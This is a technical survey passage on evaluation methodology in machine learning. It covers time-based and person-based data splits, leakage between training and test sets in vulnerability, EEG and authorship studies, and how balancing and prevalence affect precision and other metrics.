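A drawback of PrimeVul's split is that the mix of weakness types differs between its training and test sets. In *Two Views, One Fix*, Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato (2026) counted its functions by type in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for the data, make up less than 7% of the training set and more than 16% of the test set. Improper handling of exceptional conditions (CWE-703) rises from under 4% to over 10%. The shares of most other types also change.

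A random split would have hidden this shift by giving every set nearly the same mix. If the shift reflects a real change in the vulnerabilities that people find, a random split makes the test too easy, because a tool trained in one year and used in the next will face such changes. But part of the shift may have come from cataloguers starting to prefer specific labels over broad ones, in which case the code changed less than the label counts did.

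The direct effect of the mix on a score is easy to calculate. If $q_k$ is the share of type k in the training set, $q'_k$ its share in the test set and $r_k$ the model's recall on that type, the change in overall recall due to the mix alone is

$$\Delta = \sum_k (q'_k - q_k)\,r_k$$

Suppose a detector finds 10% of out-of-bounds writes and 30% of everything else. If out-of-bounds writes go from 7% to 16% of the vulnerable functions, overall recall falls only from 28.6% to 26.8%. A large drop under a time split therefore requires either that many types shift at once or that the model does worse on recent examples of the same types. Reporting recall by type lets a reader tell these two causes apart.

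Frontzkowski and colleagues also trained two models, GraphT5 and VulMaster, to repair vulnerable functions, and prompted two general language models to repair the same test functions without further training. The table shows the percentage of functions for which each model wrote exactly the developers' fix.

| Model | BigVul and CVEfixes | ICVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphT5 (trained) | 23.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 |
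| VulMaster (trained) | 20.9 | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 5.3 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 8.0 | 4.9 | 9.1 |

Frontzkowski and colleagues suggest that drift over time explains the trained models' low scores on PrimeVul. The prompted models' results partly support this. Those models did better on PrimeVul than on the other collections, so its functions do not seem inherently harder to repair, and the trained models probably scored low because they lacked similar examples in training. But the three collections also differ in how their builders chose and cleaned the functions, and the prompted models' pretraining data may have included some of the fixes. Only comparing a random split with a time split of the same collection would isolate the effect of time.

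Separate tests on early and late data can show whether newer cases are harder. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) reports that accuracy in sorting Android malware by type fell from 77.1% with a random split to 60.4% with a time split. It also reports consistently lower scores on the newer half of the data than on the older half, when each half had its own training, validation and test sets. Some of the 17-point drop therefore comes from the newer programs being harder to classify, rather than from the age of the training data.

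### Which date, and whose labels

A time split needs one date for every record, but records often have several. An Android app has a date inside its code file, a date on which a store published it, and the dates on which malware archives received it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares these dates and recommends the store's publication date, because it reflects which apps a virus scanner would have encountered at the time. Attackers can change the date inside the file, and Android developer tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The archives' dates follow the store's only loosely. For malware published in 2023, dates from the archive VirusTotal aligned with the store's no better than random dates did.

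Vulnerability datasets offer a similar choice of date. PrimeVul and *VulEval* (2024) date a vulnerability by the commit that fixed it, while Szolnoki and Antal use the date its entry was published in the public register. *A Function-level Dataset of Vulnerable and Fixed Source Code* (2026) is sorted by publication date, with a recommended split of 80%, 10% and 10%. If a project fixes a flaw in November 2022 and the public entry appears in February 2023, a cutoff of 1 January 2023 puts the function in the training set when it is dated by the fix, but in the test set when it is dated by publication. A model trained on public entries could not have had that label before February, so the publication date is safer for such a model.

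A record's label can also depend on information discovered after the record was created. Suppose a function was written in 2014 and found to be vulnerable in 2018. Anyone training a detector in 2016 would have labelled it safe. If the dataset dates the function to 2014 but gives it today's label, a model with a 2016 cutoff is trained on a discovery made two years after that cutoff. Garg et al. (2022), in *Learning from what we know*, therefore allow a model trained at time t to use only the vulnerabilities known at t. This makes the training data noisier, because code with undiscovered vulnerabilities is labelled safe. They cite earlier work by Jimenez and colleagues in which existing methods performed poorly under this condition.

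The same problem affects labels that take time to become known. If the label is whether a line disappears within ninety days, a line added ten days before the cutoff has no label yet, and using its eventual outcome leaks information from after the cutoff. One can leave out the last ninety days of training records, or use survival models like Gurov's, which can record that such a line lasted at least ten days.

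Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four vulnerability datasets as a series of yearly ones. For each year, they trained five models, including CodeBERT and LineVul, on the code and labels known by the end of that year and tested them on what became known over the following year. The scores rose and fell without a consistent trend as the training data grew.

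Chen and colleagues found that F1 rose steadily from 0.38 to 0.46 as they went from using 10% of their training data to 90%. But they sampled these subsets at random from a finished dataset, in which labels never change, so their learning curve may show an improvement that users won't see. Paramitha and colleagues go further and conclude that most of the models are not learning. The evidence is too weak to support this, because it is easy to miss a modest upward trend in a short series of yearly scores.

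They also criticise Jimenez and colleagues for testing on labels from the whole history, but this objection is weaker for testing than for training. If a model flags a function in 2016 and someone reports the flaw in 2018, the flag counts as a false alarm under the next year's labels and as a success under the final labels. The final labels are the better guide to whether the model was right, while the next year's labels show how the tool would have looked to a team judging it after its first year.

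### One cutoff is one draw

The result of a time split also depends on the cutoff date. Gurov repeated the forward evaluation at five cutoffs between July 2022 and July 2024, each time testing on lines added in the next six months. Concordance for removal ranged from 0.55, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The 0.72 in the comparison of splits is the top of this range, so the gap between a file split and a typical forward test is larger than 0.11. Concordance for local edits varied less, from 0.70 to 0.76.

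Removal is unstable because it depends on which projects happen to be clearing out code. At one cutoff, a single repository accounted for 37.5% of the deaths in the test period. When Gurov predicted deletions of any kind at that cutoff, concordance was 0.68 to 0.69 with that repository included and 0.59 to 0.61 without it.

Chow and colleagues call this effect temporal luck, and it also occurs in other fields. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) tested a detector of attacks on electricity networks at eight successive cutoffs. The F1 score, averaged over classes, was 0.88 overall but ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across cutoffs, and a separate split that trained on the first 75% of the data gave 0.80. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of models that predict clicks, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the time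 split at one cutoff and less than 0.001 higher at another. Someone who tested only the second cutoff would have concluded that time order doesn't matter. The gap also varies between datasets, as *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) found for predictions of how far a post or a scientific paper will spread.

The remedy is to test at several cutoff dates. The length of each test window should match the time between retrainings, so a company that retrains every six months tests on six months of data. At each cutoff, the developers train a fresh model on everything older, using only the labels known at that date, and score it on the next window. They report every score, or at least the average and the range. To compare two models, they test both at the same cutoffs and count how often each one scores higher.

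A validation period between the training and test periods can leave the model out of date before testing starts. *VulEval* trains on vulnerabilities fixed before 21 March 2018, validates on later ones fixed before 21 July 2022 and tests on the rest. Its validation set holds 10% of the data but covers more than four years, so the model is already that far out of date when the test period begins. A company that retrains regularly would never use such an old model. Once developers have chosen their settings, they can retrain on the training and validation data together before running the test, which brings the model up to date for the start of the test period.

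Scores from successive cutoffs are not independent, because each training set contains the previous one. Early cutoffs also leave less data to train on, so scores may rise over time because there is more data, not because the cases get easier. A training window of fixed length, which drops the oldest records as it moves forward, removes that difference. If scores decline towards the present, as they did for the electricity networks, their average is too optimistic, and the scores from the most recent cutoffs better predict future performance.

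## How should data be split when each person contributes many records?

The right split depends on whether the model will be used on people or projects from its training data. A company that retrains its code tool every January mostly uses it on projects that were in the training data, while a medical model may be used on either new or familiar people. Suppose researchers record 50 people for a week and cut the recordings into thousands of short segments. If a clinic will use the model to diagnose new patients, the test set has to consist of people who are absent from the training set. If a watch will learn its owner's habits and warn of a relapse, the test set has to consist of later records from people in the training set. If the model has to identify the author of a program or story, the test authors have to appear in the training set, but the programming task or the text has to be new.

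### When the person will be new

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the danger of a random split with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. The patients are slower on average, so a model might learn that slow walkers are ill. That rule is wrong about the slow healthy person and the fast patient, which gives an accuracy of about 50% on people held out of training. (A model that copied the label of the person with the nearest speed would get all four wrong.)

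Suppose each person has ten records and the researchers split the records at random. The training set almost certainly contains other records at exactly 0.4 metres per second, all labelled healthy, so the model classifies the slow healthy person correctly. It classifies the other three people correctly for the same reason, and accuracy is 100%. But the model has only learned to recognise these four people by their walking speeds, which doesn't help it classify a fifth.

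They then tried both splits on real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up or down stairs. A random forest classified the activity in each of 10,299 records, which cover 2.56 seconds each. With a random split, the error was about 2%, however many people or folds they used. With people held out, it was 27% for two people, 9% for 30 people in two folds and about 7% for 30 people in 30 folds. The 27% comes from training on one person and testing on another, so most of it reflects the tiny training set. Comparing 2% with 7% is fairer, because with 30 people in 30 folds both models learned from nearly all the data.

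#### A simulation with a known answer

To find out which estimate is closer to the truth, Saeb and colleagues generated artificial patients by adding up four terms:

$$y = a\beta + bu + cv + d\varepsilon$$

Here y is the value of one feature in one record, and the disease term β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The terms u, v and ε are random numbers. For each feature, u is the same in all of a person's records but differs between people, v is new in every record, and ε is the same for everybody. The constant b therefore sets how much people differ from each other, and c sets how much one person's records vary.

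They fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1, and gave each person 100 records with ten features. They varied b and c from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32. For each model, they trained a random forest on half of the data and tested it on the other half, then tested it on ten newly generated people to measure its true error.

An extreme case shows what the equation does. If b is 2 and c is 0, all records of one person are identical, so a random split in effect tests the model on copies. For new people, even the best possible rule, which adds up the ten features, would be wrong at a rate of

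$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a\sqrt{10}}{b}\right) = \Phi(-0.79) \approx 0.21$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A random split can thus report an error near zero when no model could do better than 21%.

Across the settings tested, the error on held-out people was close to the true error, while the random split greatly understated it. The gap was widest with few people and narrowed as more were added, since individuals become harder to tell apart in a larger group, but it had not closed at 32 people.

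Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 split the data by record and 34 by person. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with splits by record and 13.0% with splits by person. The papers studied different conditions with different methods, so this gap is weaker evidence than the simulation. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, with medians of 9.0 and 10.5 citations.

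#### Brain recordings and voices

EEG studies are especially prone to data leakage because researchers routinely cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds to get enough training data. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reused two published neural network designs without tuning and changed only the split.

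One network was trained to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It classified 99.8% of the segments correctly under a random split, but only 53.0% when the split kept each person's segments together. The second figure has a confidence interval from 43.1% to 64.8%, so the network may have done no better than chance.

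The other network detected epileptic seizures in recordings of 14 patients, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. This drop is smaller, probably because recognising the patient does not reveal whether a segment contains a seizure. Every patient has segments with and without a seizure, whereas each person in the Alzheimer's data has the same label throughout. The network can still score higher by learning what a seizure looks like in a particular patient.

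Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 papers that applied neural networks to EEG and found only 17 that clearly avoided this leak. They counted a paper as leaky if it described segments but did not mention keeping people together, so some of the other 46 may have split correctly without saying so.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a 2026 study of depression, tested whether identity alone can produce near-perfect scores. The researchers trained a classifier only to recognise people, without showing it any diagnoses, then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it named. This reached an AUC of 1.000. An ordinary depression classifier scored 0.9996 under a random split and 0.939 with people held out. The random-split score therefore did not show how well the classifier detects depression in new people, which it seems to do well.

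The size of the drop varies widely between models. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports results for six families of model on data from 121 children. Classifiers that used hand-designed features lost more than 24 percentage points of accuracy when tested on children held out of training, while a small neural network still reached 72.7%. Inflated scores can therefore also mislead researchers about which method to develop further.

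Identifying each person correctly can take some care. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* used data in which the folders for depressed and healthy people had the same subject numbers, so the researchers identified each person by folder and number together. Grouping by number alone would have put two people on the same side of the split. That would not by itself leak information between training and test data, but averaging predictions by number would then have mixed a patient with a healthy person. With the combined identifier and people held out, the best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on the two classes) of 93.5%.

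### Thousands of records, dozens of people

Holding out whole people keeps anyone from appearing in both the training and test data, but it does not make one person's records independent of each other. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated groups of 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 records each, where the records were unrelated to the label. He kept each person's records on one side of the split and measured how often a test at the 5% level still reported an effect.

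A test that treated every record as an independent case found a false effect in 70% to 80% of the simulations, and adding people did not help. The average AUC was between 0.48 and 0.53, so the scores were unbiased on average, but the test overstated their certainty. If the few positive people happen to differ slightly from the others, all their records share that chance difference, and the test treats each record as new evidence.

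Resampling whole people instead of records reduced false alarms to 10–17%. The best method was to shuffle the labels among people, rerun the entire analysis each time, including building the folds, and count how often a shuffled dataset scored as well as the real one. This produced false alarms in 2.5–10% of simulations.

Alve also applied the shuffling test to two real datasets. On wrist-movement data from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, the AUC was 0.928, and none of 201 shuffles reached it. On smartphone data from 38 students, seven of them depressed, the AUC was 0.636, and 9 of 57 shuffles matched or exceeded it. The smartphone dataset had more records (1,938 against 788) but too few depressed people to support a conclusion. Across six ways of dividing the same students into folds, the AUC ranged from roughly 0.62 to 0.82.

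The same problem shows up in voice recordings. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a Parkinson's classifier's AUC fell from 0.892 with a random split to 0.780 with people held out. When the researchers divided the people into folds in ten other ways and pooled the predictions, the average AUC was 0.693. Three quarters of the participants had Parkinson's, so a test fold sometimes contained only one or two healthy people. In the pooled comparison, the inflation was 0.200, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.330, so it is real but could be modest or large.

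An average can also hide large differences between people. In a simulation of EEG segments from 30 people, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy with a random split and 71.0% with one person held out at a time. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 50% to 95%, so a clinic would need to know that range as well as the 71% average.

### The objection that holding out people can be wrong

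*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains objections to the paper by Saeb and colleagues from two of its referees, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team. Little accepts that models can learn to identify people, but he denies that this makes a random split invalid or that holding out people is the solution.

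His argument assumes that each record is drawn independently, by picking a person at random and then drawing a record from that person's own distribution. The records cluster because each person's values are close together, but no record depends on any other. A random split therefore gives two independent sets with the same distribution, which is all that the standard theory of cross-validation requires. If a person is held out instead, the test records come from a distribution that is missing from the training set, so the two sets no longer have the same distribution. For this kind of data, then, a random split is right and a split by person gives a wrong estimate.

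To support the model, Little uses voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he shows, the distribution of each person's values differed significantly from everyone else's. The correlation between successive records of the same person averaged only 0.06, so he found no sign of the dependence that is supposed to justify holding out all of a person's records.

If removing a person from the training data also removes part of the pattern that links features to disease, no model can learn that part. A higher error on held-out people might then mean that the test is too hard, not that the random split is too easy.

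Little's last point concerns confounds, which are differences between the groups unrelated to the disease. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age and do well under a random split. It will also do well on held-out people, because the held-out healthy people are young too. Readers might then trust the result more because the researchers tested on new people. Little suggests running both the random split and the split by person, treating an unexpected gap between their results as a sign that the model identifies people, and then removing the cause.

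Varoquaux takes a middle position. He agrees that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it, and that training on less varied data can weaken a model. But he thinks the intended use should decide the split. If a model will be used on new patients, he says, its error should be averaged over people, so all of a person's data belongs on one side of the split. If it will follow a known patient, its error should be measured given that person's past, so the person's data belongs on both sides.

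Proponents of splitting by person argue that a random split of records would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses, because it could recognise people who appear in both the training and test sets. They also argue that if researchers recruit participants at random from the population, a held-out participant is as good a test as a future patient. They concede that even a split by person can be too optimistic when developers try many versions of a model on the same people, because the developers will fit their choices to those people.

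#### What settles it

Ordinary cross-validation gives a fair estimate, even when records are correlated, if each held-out record relates to its training set in the same way as a future record will. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) gave this criterion for squared error in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*. Yuval and Rosset (2025) proved that it works for any measure of error in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*.

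They also derived the size of the error when the criterion fails. For right-or-wrong predictions coded as 0 and 1, the amount to add to the cross-validated error rate is

$$w = 2\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_{cv},\, y) - \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_{new},\, y_{new})\right]$$

The first covariance measures how closely predictions follow the labels in cross-validation, and the second does the same for future cases. The formula assumes that features and labels have the same distribution in both. In the walking-speed example, the random split predicts every label correctly and half the people are ill, so the first covariance is 1/4. For new people, the "slow means ill" rule is right half the time, so the second covariance is 0. The correction is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which raises the reported error from 0% to the true 50%.

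Little's model draws future records at random from the same people as the training records. The two covariances are then equal, and his conclusion follows. But when a clinic diagnoses newcomers, each new patient brings a personal term u that was absent from the training data. The test for that use should include the difference in distribution that Little objects to, because the difference will occur with every new patient.

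His correlation of 0.06 does not show which of the two views is right either. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, a person's records vary independently around that person's average, so their serial correlation is also zero, yet the random split still understated the error. The records share an average, which serial correlation does not measure.

Underfitting is a reasonable concern when there are few people to train on, as the 27% error after training on one person shows. It does not explain the gap in the simulation, where the error on held-out people was close to the error on new people.

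Splitting data by person does not remove confounds such as age, so researchers have to deal with them by other means. In the data that Brookshire and colleagues used, the Alzheimer's patients were 73.9 years old on average and the comparison group 63.9, so a better network might have scored well above 50% on new people just by detecting age. The authors' reply does not address this confound. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the researchers tested the model on a subset in which age and movement were unrelated. Alve worried that five of the 23 depressed participants were hospital inpatients, whose ward routine might have changed how they moved. Without them, the AUC was 0.927 instead of 0.928. The patients had also recorded fewer days, and comparing people with similar lengths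 of recording lowered the AUC to 0.890.

### When the model already knows the person

For a model that follows known patients, Saeb and colleagues recommend training on each person's earlier records and testing on their later ones. A random split is wrong here too. It correctly puts each person's records in both the training and test sets, but it also trains the model on records from after the moment of prediction, which may reveal that the person later became ill.

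Time also matters because records from the same day can be alike, for instance if someone attached the sensor differently that day. Yuval and Rosset consider data in which researchers measure the same people on several days, and two records are alike if they share a person or a day. If the model will be used on the same people on future days, whole days have to be held out of training. If it will be used on new people on new days, the people in the test set have to be held out as well.

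The seizure data contain 47 seizures and about 47 minutes of seizure recordings, or roughly 40 segments of 1.5 seconds per seizure. A random split puts segments of the same seizure in both the training and test sets, so the 79.1% is probably too high even for a device that learns from a patient's past seizures to detect the next one. A test of such a device would hold out each patient's later seizures, and its result would probably lie between 65.1% and 79.1%. Brookshire and colleagues doubt that such devices would be practical, because every patient would first need a large set of labelled recordings.

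When choosing between splitting by person and by record, it is safer to ask whether the model will be used on people in its training data than whether the task is diagnosis or prognosis. Saeb and colleagues pair diagnosis with splitting by person and prognosis with splitting by record. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023), in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial for health-care researchers, describe the matter as still debated and suggest considering the opposite, with splitting by record for diagnosis at a single visit and by person for prognosis over time. Either pairing can be right, since a hospital may diagnose a patient it has treated for years or forecast the course of a disease in someone it has never seen.

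When the right split would leave too little data, Yuval and Rosset propose correcting the performance estimate instead. They fit a statistical model of how people and days differ and use it to generate many sets of artificial labels. They then retrain the predictive model on each set and estimate the correction, w, from how closely the predictions follow the labels. The correction is only as accurate as the statistical model, and the retraining can take a lot of computation.

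### When the person is the label

Authorship attribution means identifying which of a known set of people wrote a text or program. Authors' texts differ in subject as well as style, so the split has to stop the model from identifying authors by subject.

Horváth (2026), in *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education*, studied code authorship in programming courses, where an instructor may want to know whether a submission fits a student's earlier work. Students on a course solve the same assignments, often from the same starting code, so two solutions can look alike because of the task. He therefore held out one whole assignment at a time, trained on the others, and ranked the candidate students for each solution. For comparison, he used solutions from Google's Code Jam and Kick Start programming contests, holding out contest problems.

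The model ranked the right person first for 93.8% of Kick Start contest solutions on average, but for only 9.4% of the course solutions when it used the code alone. Adding the history of each student's repository, such as commit times and their distance from the deadline, raised the course figure to 23.3%. Guessing among 100 students would give 1%. Contest programmers reuse personal templates and abbreviations from one problem to the next, which probably explains much of the difference. Contest scores would therefore greatly overstate how well such a tool works in a classroom.

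Horváth also ran a random split, with 30% of the solutions as the test set. The table gives the share of solutions for which the model ranked the right person first.

| Data | Assignments or problems held out | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| Kick Start 2021, 100 people | 0.967 | 0.954 |
| Code Jam 2021, 500 people | 0.752 | 0.703 |
| Code Jam 2020, five solutions per person | 0.470 | 0.428 |
| Courses 2022, code and repository history | 0.292 | 0.187 |
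| Courses 2021, code only | 0.138 | 0.082 |

The random split gave the lower score in these rows and in the other five that Horváth lists, but this doesn't show that shared assignments are harmless. He warns that the difference in scores does not measure leakage, because the two splits produce sets that differ in size and make-up. For example, one of his course datasets has 651 solutions by 100 students to seven assignments. Holding out one assignment leaves about 5.6 solutions per student for training, while a random 70% leaves about 4.6.

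Another reason is probably that each student in that dataset handed in about one solution per assignment. Under a random split, nearly all the training solutions to the same assignment as a test solution come from other students, so a model that relies on features of the assignment will name the wrong student. A shared origin inflates the score only when the related records also share the label. Isolating the effect of the split would require both versions to have the same number of training solutions per student.

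Even testing on held-out assignments doesn't match an instructor's situation. When the fourth assignment comes in, the instructor has only the first three to compare it with, but Horváth also trained the model on later ones. Beginners change how they write code during a course, so a split in time order would be a closer match and might give lower scores.

With literary texts, related records do share a label, because every passage of a novel has the same author. Avram and Ţurcaş, who kept all parts of a work together in their Romanian corpus, write that splitting passages at random would inflate the scores, though they did not measure by how much. Few of those works span several files, so splitting whole files at random would have done little harm. Cutting each file into short windows, as one of their classifiers does, and then splitting the windows at random would be the danger.

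Their own classifier, which uses the frequencies and positions of single characters, named the right author for 54 of the 58 held-out works. A standard classifier that counts sequences of two to five characters got all 58 right. Because this score was perfect, they looked for leaks. They found no exact copies across the split, but one test work by Eminescu was nearly the same as a training text, and 27 of the 63 test files contained their own title. The score stayed at 58 after they masked names and titles and deleted the first and last lines of each file.

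Even when whole works are held out, a classifier may still recognise an author by other things their works share, such as period, genre and one publisher's spelling and punctuation. Part of the signal is in such surface details. A version of the classifier that counted only single characters and a few summary statistics got 53 works right, and 47 when Avram and Ţurcaş restricted it to letters. Some of the punctuation may be an editor's, and testing the model on other editions of the same authors' works would show how much.

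## How should labels be balanced, and in which set?

The cases people most want a classifier to find are usually rare. Few functions in a code base have a security flaw, and few people in a screening programme have the disease. A model trained on such data can make few mistakes while missing every positive, so researchers often use balanced sampling, which means choosing records so that each label appears equally often. Balancing the training set may help a model learn the rare class, but balancing the test set changes what the score means, because positives are rarer in real use. Adding records to balance the data before splitting it can also leak test information into training.

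### Precision depends on prevalence

Prevalence, written π, is the share of positive cases in a set of data. Suppose a detector has a recall of R and a false positive rate of F. Among n cases, it correctly flags πRn positives and wrongly flags (1 − π)Fn negatives. Its precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 is run on 10,000 functions. If half the functions are vulnerable, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 vulnerable ones and 500 safe ones, so its precision is 90%. If 1% are vulnerable, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 vulnerable functions and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so its precision is 90/1,080, or 8.3%.

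*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) gives formulas of this kind for many other measures. The table applies some of them to the same detector.

| Measure | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

AUC does not change with prevalence either, but PR-AUC does. Accuracy is πR + (1 − π)(1 − F), which stays at 0.90 here only because the detector is right equally often on both classes. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector that flags nothing has a higher accuracy, 99%.

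Li also compared 18 measures in 156 simulated scenarios that differed in prevalence. AUC varied least across them, both in its value for each model and in how it ranked the models. That makes it a good measure for comparing results from datasets with different shares of positives. But it doesn't show how many alarms will be false, which depends on prevalence.

#### Converting a score from a balanced test

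If a paper reports precision p and recall R on a test set with prevalence $\pi_t$, the false positive rate follows from the same formula:

$$F = R\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}$$

Putting this F and the real prevalence into the first formula gives the expected precision in use. The last factor in the formula for F is 1 when the test set is balanced, so a detector with 80% precision and 60% recall on such a set has a false positive rate of F = 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15. At a real prevalence of 2%, its precision is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.147), or 7.5%, and its F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

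Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on a detector that looks for economic announcements in the price of stock-market futures. They ran it on three sets of dates labelled from official calendars. All 140 dates of Federal Reserve statements had an announcement, and precision was 100%. Of 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% had one (the US jobs figures), and precision was 91%. Of 1,569 business days around the middle of the month, only 10.5% had one (the inflation figures), and precision was 18.3%.

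Averaging the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third, while the formula predicted 17.7%. The Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed this gap because they included no negatives, and so gave no information about the false positive rate.

Huang and colleagues' counts only partly support their claim that recall and the false positive rate carry over between sets while precision does not. The false positive rate was 31% on the Fridays and 35% on the mid-month days, but recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and 66% to 68% on the others. The prediction of 17.7% used the recall measured on the mid-month days, which a developer would not know in advance.

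### Balanced and natural test sets for code

*Deep Learning Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how balancing the test set affects results for tools that detect misleading method names in Java, such as a method called `getAddress` that returns only the destination address. Earlier evaluations had all used the same test set, with 1,402 bad names and 1,403 good ones. From the histories of 430 projects, Wang and colleagues collected 2,443 bad names, which they checked by hand, and 1,296,743 good ones, a ratio of 1 to 531. They tested five detectors on the full set and on a balanced subset.

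| Detector | Recall, balanced test | Precision, balanced test | Precision, natural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMCC | 70.0% | 54.4% | 0.3% |
| CAN | 96.2% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| MNire | 91.9% | 56.4% | 0.3% |
| Cognac | 93.1% | 53.3% | 0.5% |
| GTNM | 83.7% | 55.1% | 0.4% |

Recall hardly changed on the natural test set, as the formula assumes. The balanced results should already have raised doubts, because the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.70, and a rule that flags every name gets 0.67 on balanced data, with a precision of 50%.

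A natural test set needs much cleaner labels than a balanced one. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 "good" names and disagreed with 4.4% of the labels. If that rate holds for all 1.3 million, about 57,000 bad names are labelled good, over 20 times as many as the 2,443 labelled bad. A perfect detector would flag both groups, and its measured precision would be about 4%. Label errors don't explain the five detectors' poor results, though, because the detectors flagged between 58% and 82% of the good names in the balanced test.

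Researchers can also balance the test data unintentionally. In *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift*, Medeiros, Silva and Miranda (2026) studied flaky tests, which are automated software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. They collected 91 flaky tests and 22,349 stable ones from 15 open-source projects, so 0.4% were flaky. To help the classifiers learn, they drew 91 of the stable tests at random and ran five-fold cross-validation on the 182 tests, repeating the draw 30 times. Because they balanced the data before dividing it into folds, the held-out folds were balanced too.

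Medeiros and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't apply in production. They published the average counts of right and wrong predictions, so readers can work out what the precision would be at the natural rate.

| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced | Precision, balanced | Precision at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82% | 8% | 0.86 | 92% | 3.9% |
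| Support vector machine | 90% | 15% | 0.87 | 86% | 2.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 91% | 23% | 0.85 | 81% | 1.6% |

On the full collection, the random forest would flag about 75 of the 91 flaky tests and about 1,840 stable ones. The three classifiers have nearly the same F1 on balanced data, but at the natural rate of flaky tests, an alarm from the random forest is correct more than twice as often as one from naive Bayes. A balanced test set can lead developers to choose the wrong model because it gives false alarms too little weight.

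### Balancing within each project

A model can use the project as a shortcut, as it could in the ten-project example, even if the dataset has equal numbers of positives and negatives overall. Suppose the dataset contained only two of those projects, A and B, with 100 functions each, and that 90% of the functions in A and 10% of those in B were vulnerable. The labels would be balanced overall, but guessing from the project alone would be right 90% of the time.

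Balanced sampling within groups removes this shortcut:

1. Assign whole projects to the training, validation and test sets.
2. In each project, count the positives and the negatives, and call the smaller number m.
3. Draw m positives and m negatives at random from that project.
4. Repeat the draw several times and average the scores, since one draw may be unusual.

Here, m is 10 in both projects, so the sample contains ten vulnerable and ten safe functions from each. Guessing a function's label from its project alone is therefore right 50% of the time.

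The balanced sample leaves out 160 of project A's 200 functions, whereas weighting uses all of them. If a project has N functions and P positives, each positive gets the weight N/(2P) and each negative N/(2(N − P)), so both labels count equally within the project. In project A, a vulnerable function then has a weight of 0.56 and a safe one a weight of 5. The 20 safe functions still limit the precision of the estimate, but the 200 weighted functions give about the same precision as 72 equally weighted ones, compared with 40 in the balanced sample.

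Another option is to compute AUC within projects, comparing each positive only with negatives from the same project. This uses every record and needs no random draws. In the example, a model that predicts from the project alone has an AUC of 0.90 when all the functions are pooled and 0.50 within projects.

Wang and colleagues balanced their smaller test set in this way, taking more good names from projects that had more bad ones. Medeiros and colleagues drew their stable tests from all projects together. One of their projects, Nuke, has 11 flaky tests and 126 stable ones, while another, sentry-cocoa, has 3 and 5,041. A random draw of 91 stable tests contains on average 0.5 from Nuke and 20.5 from sentry-cocoa, so a classifier that recognised the project could call everything in Nuke flaky and everything in sentry-cocoa stable. A rule like this for all 15 projects would be right about 75%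 of the time, compared with 87% for the random forest.

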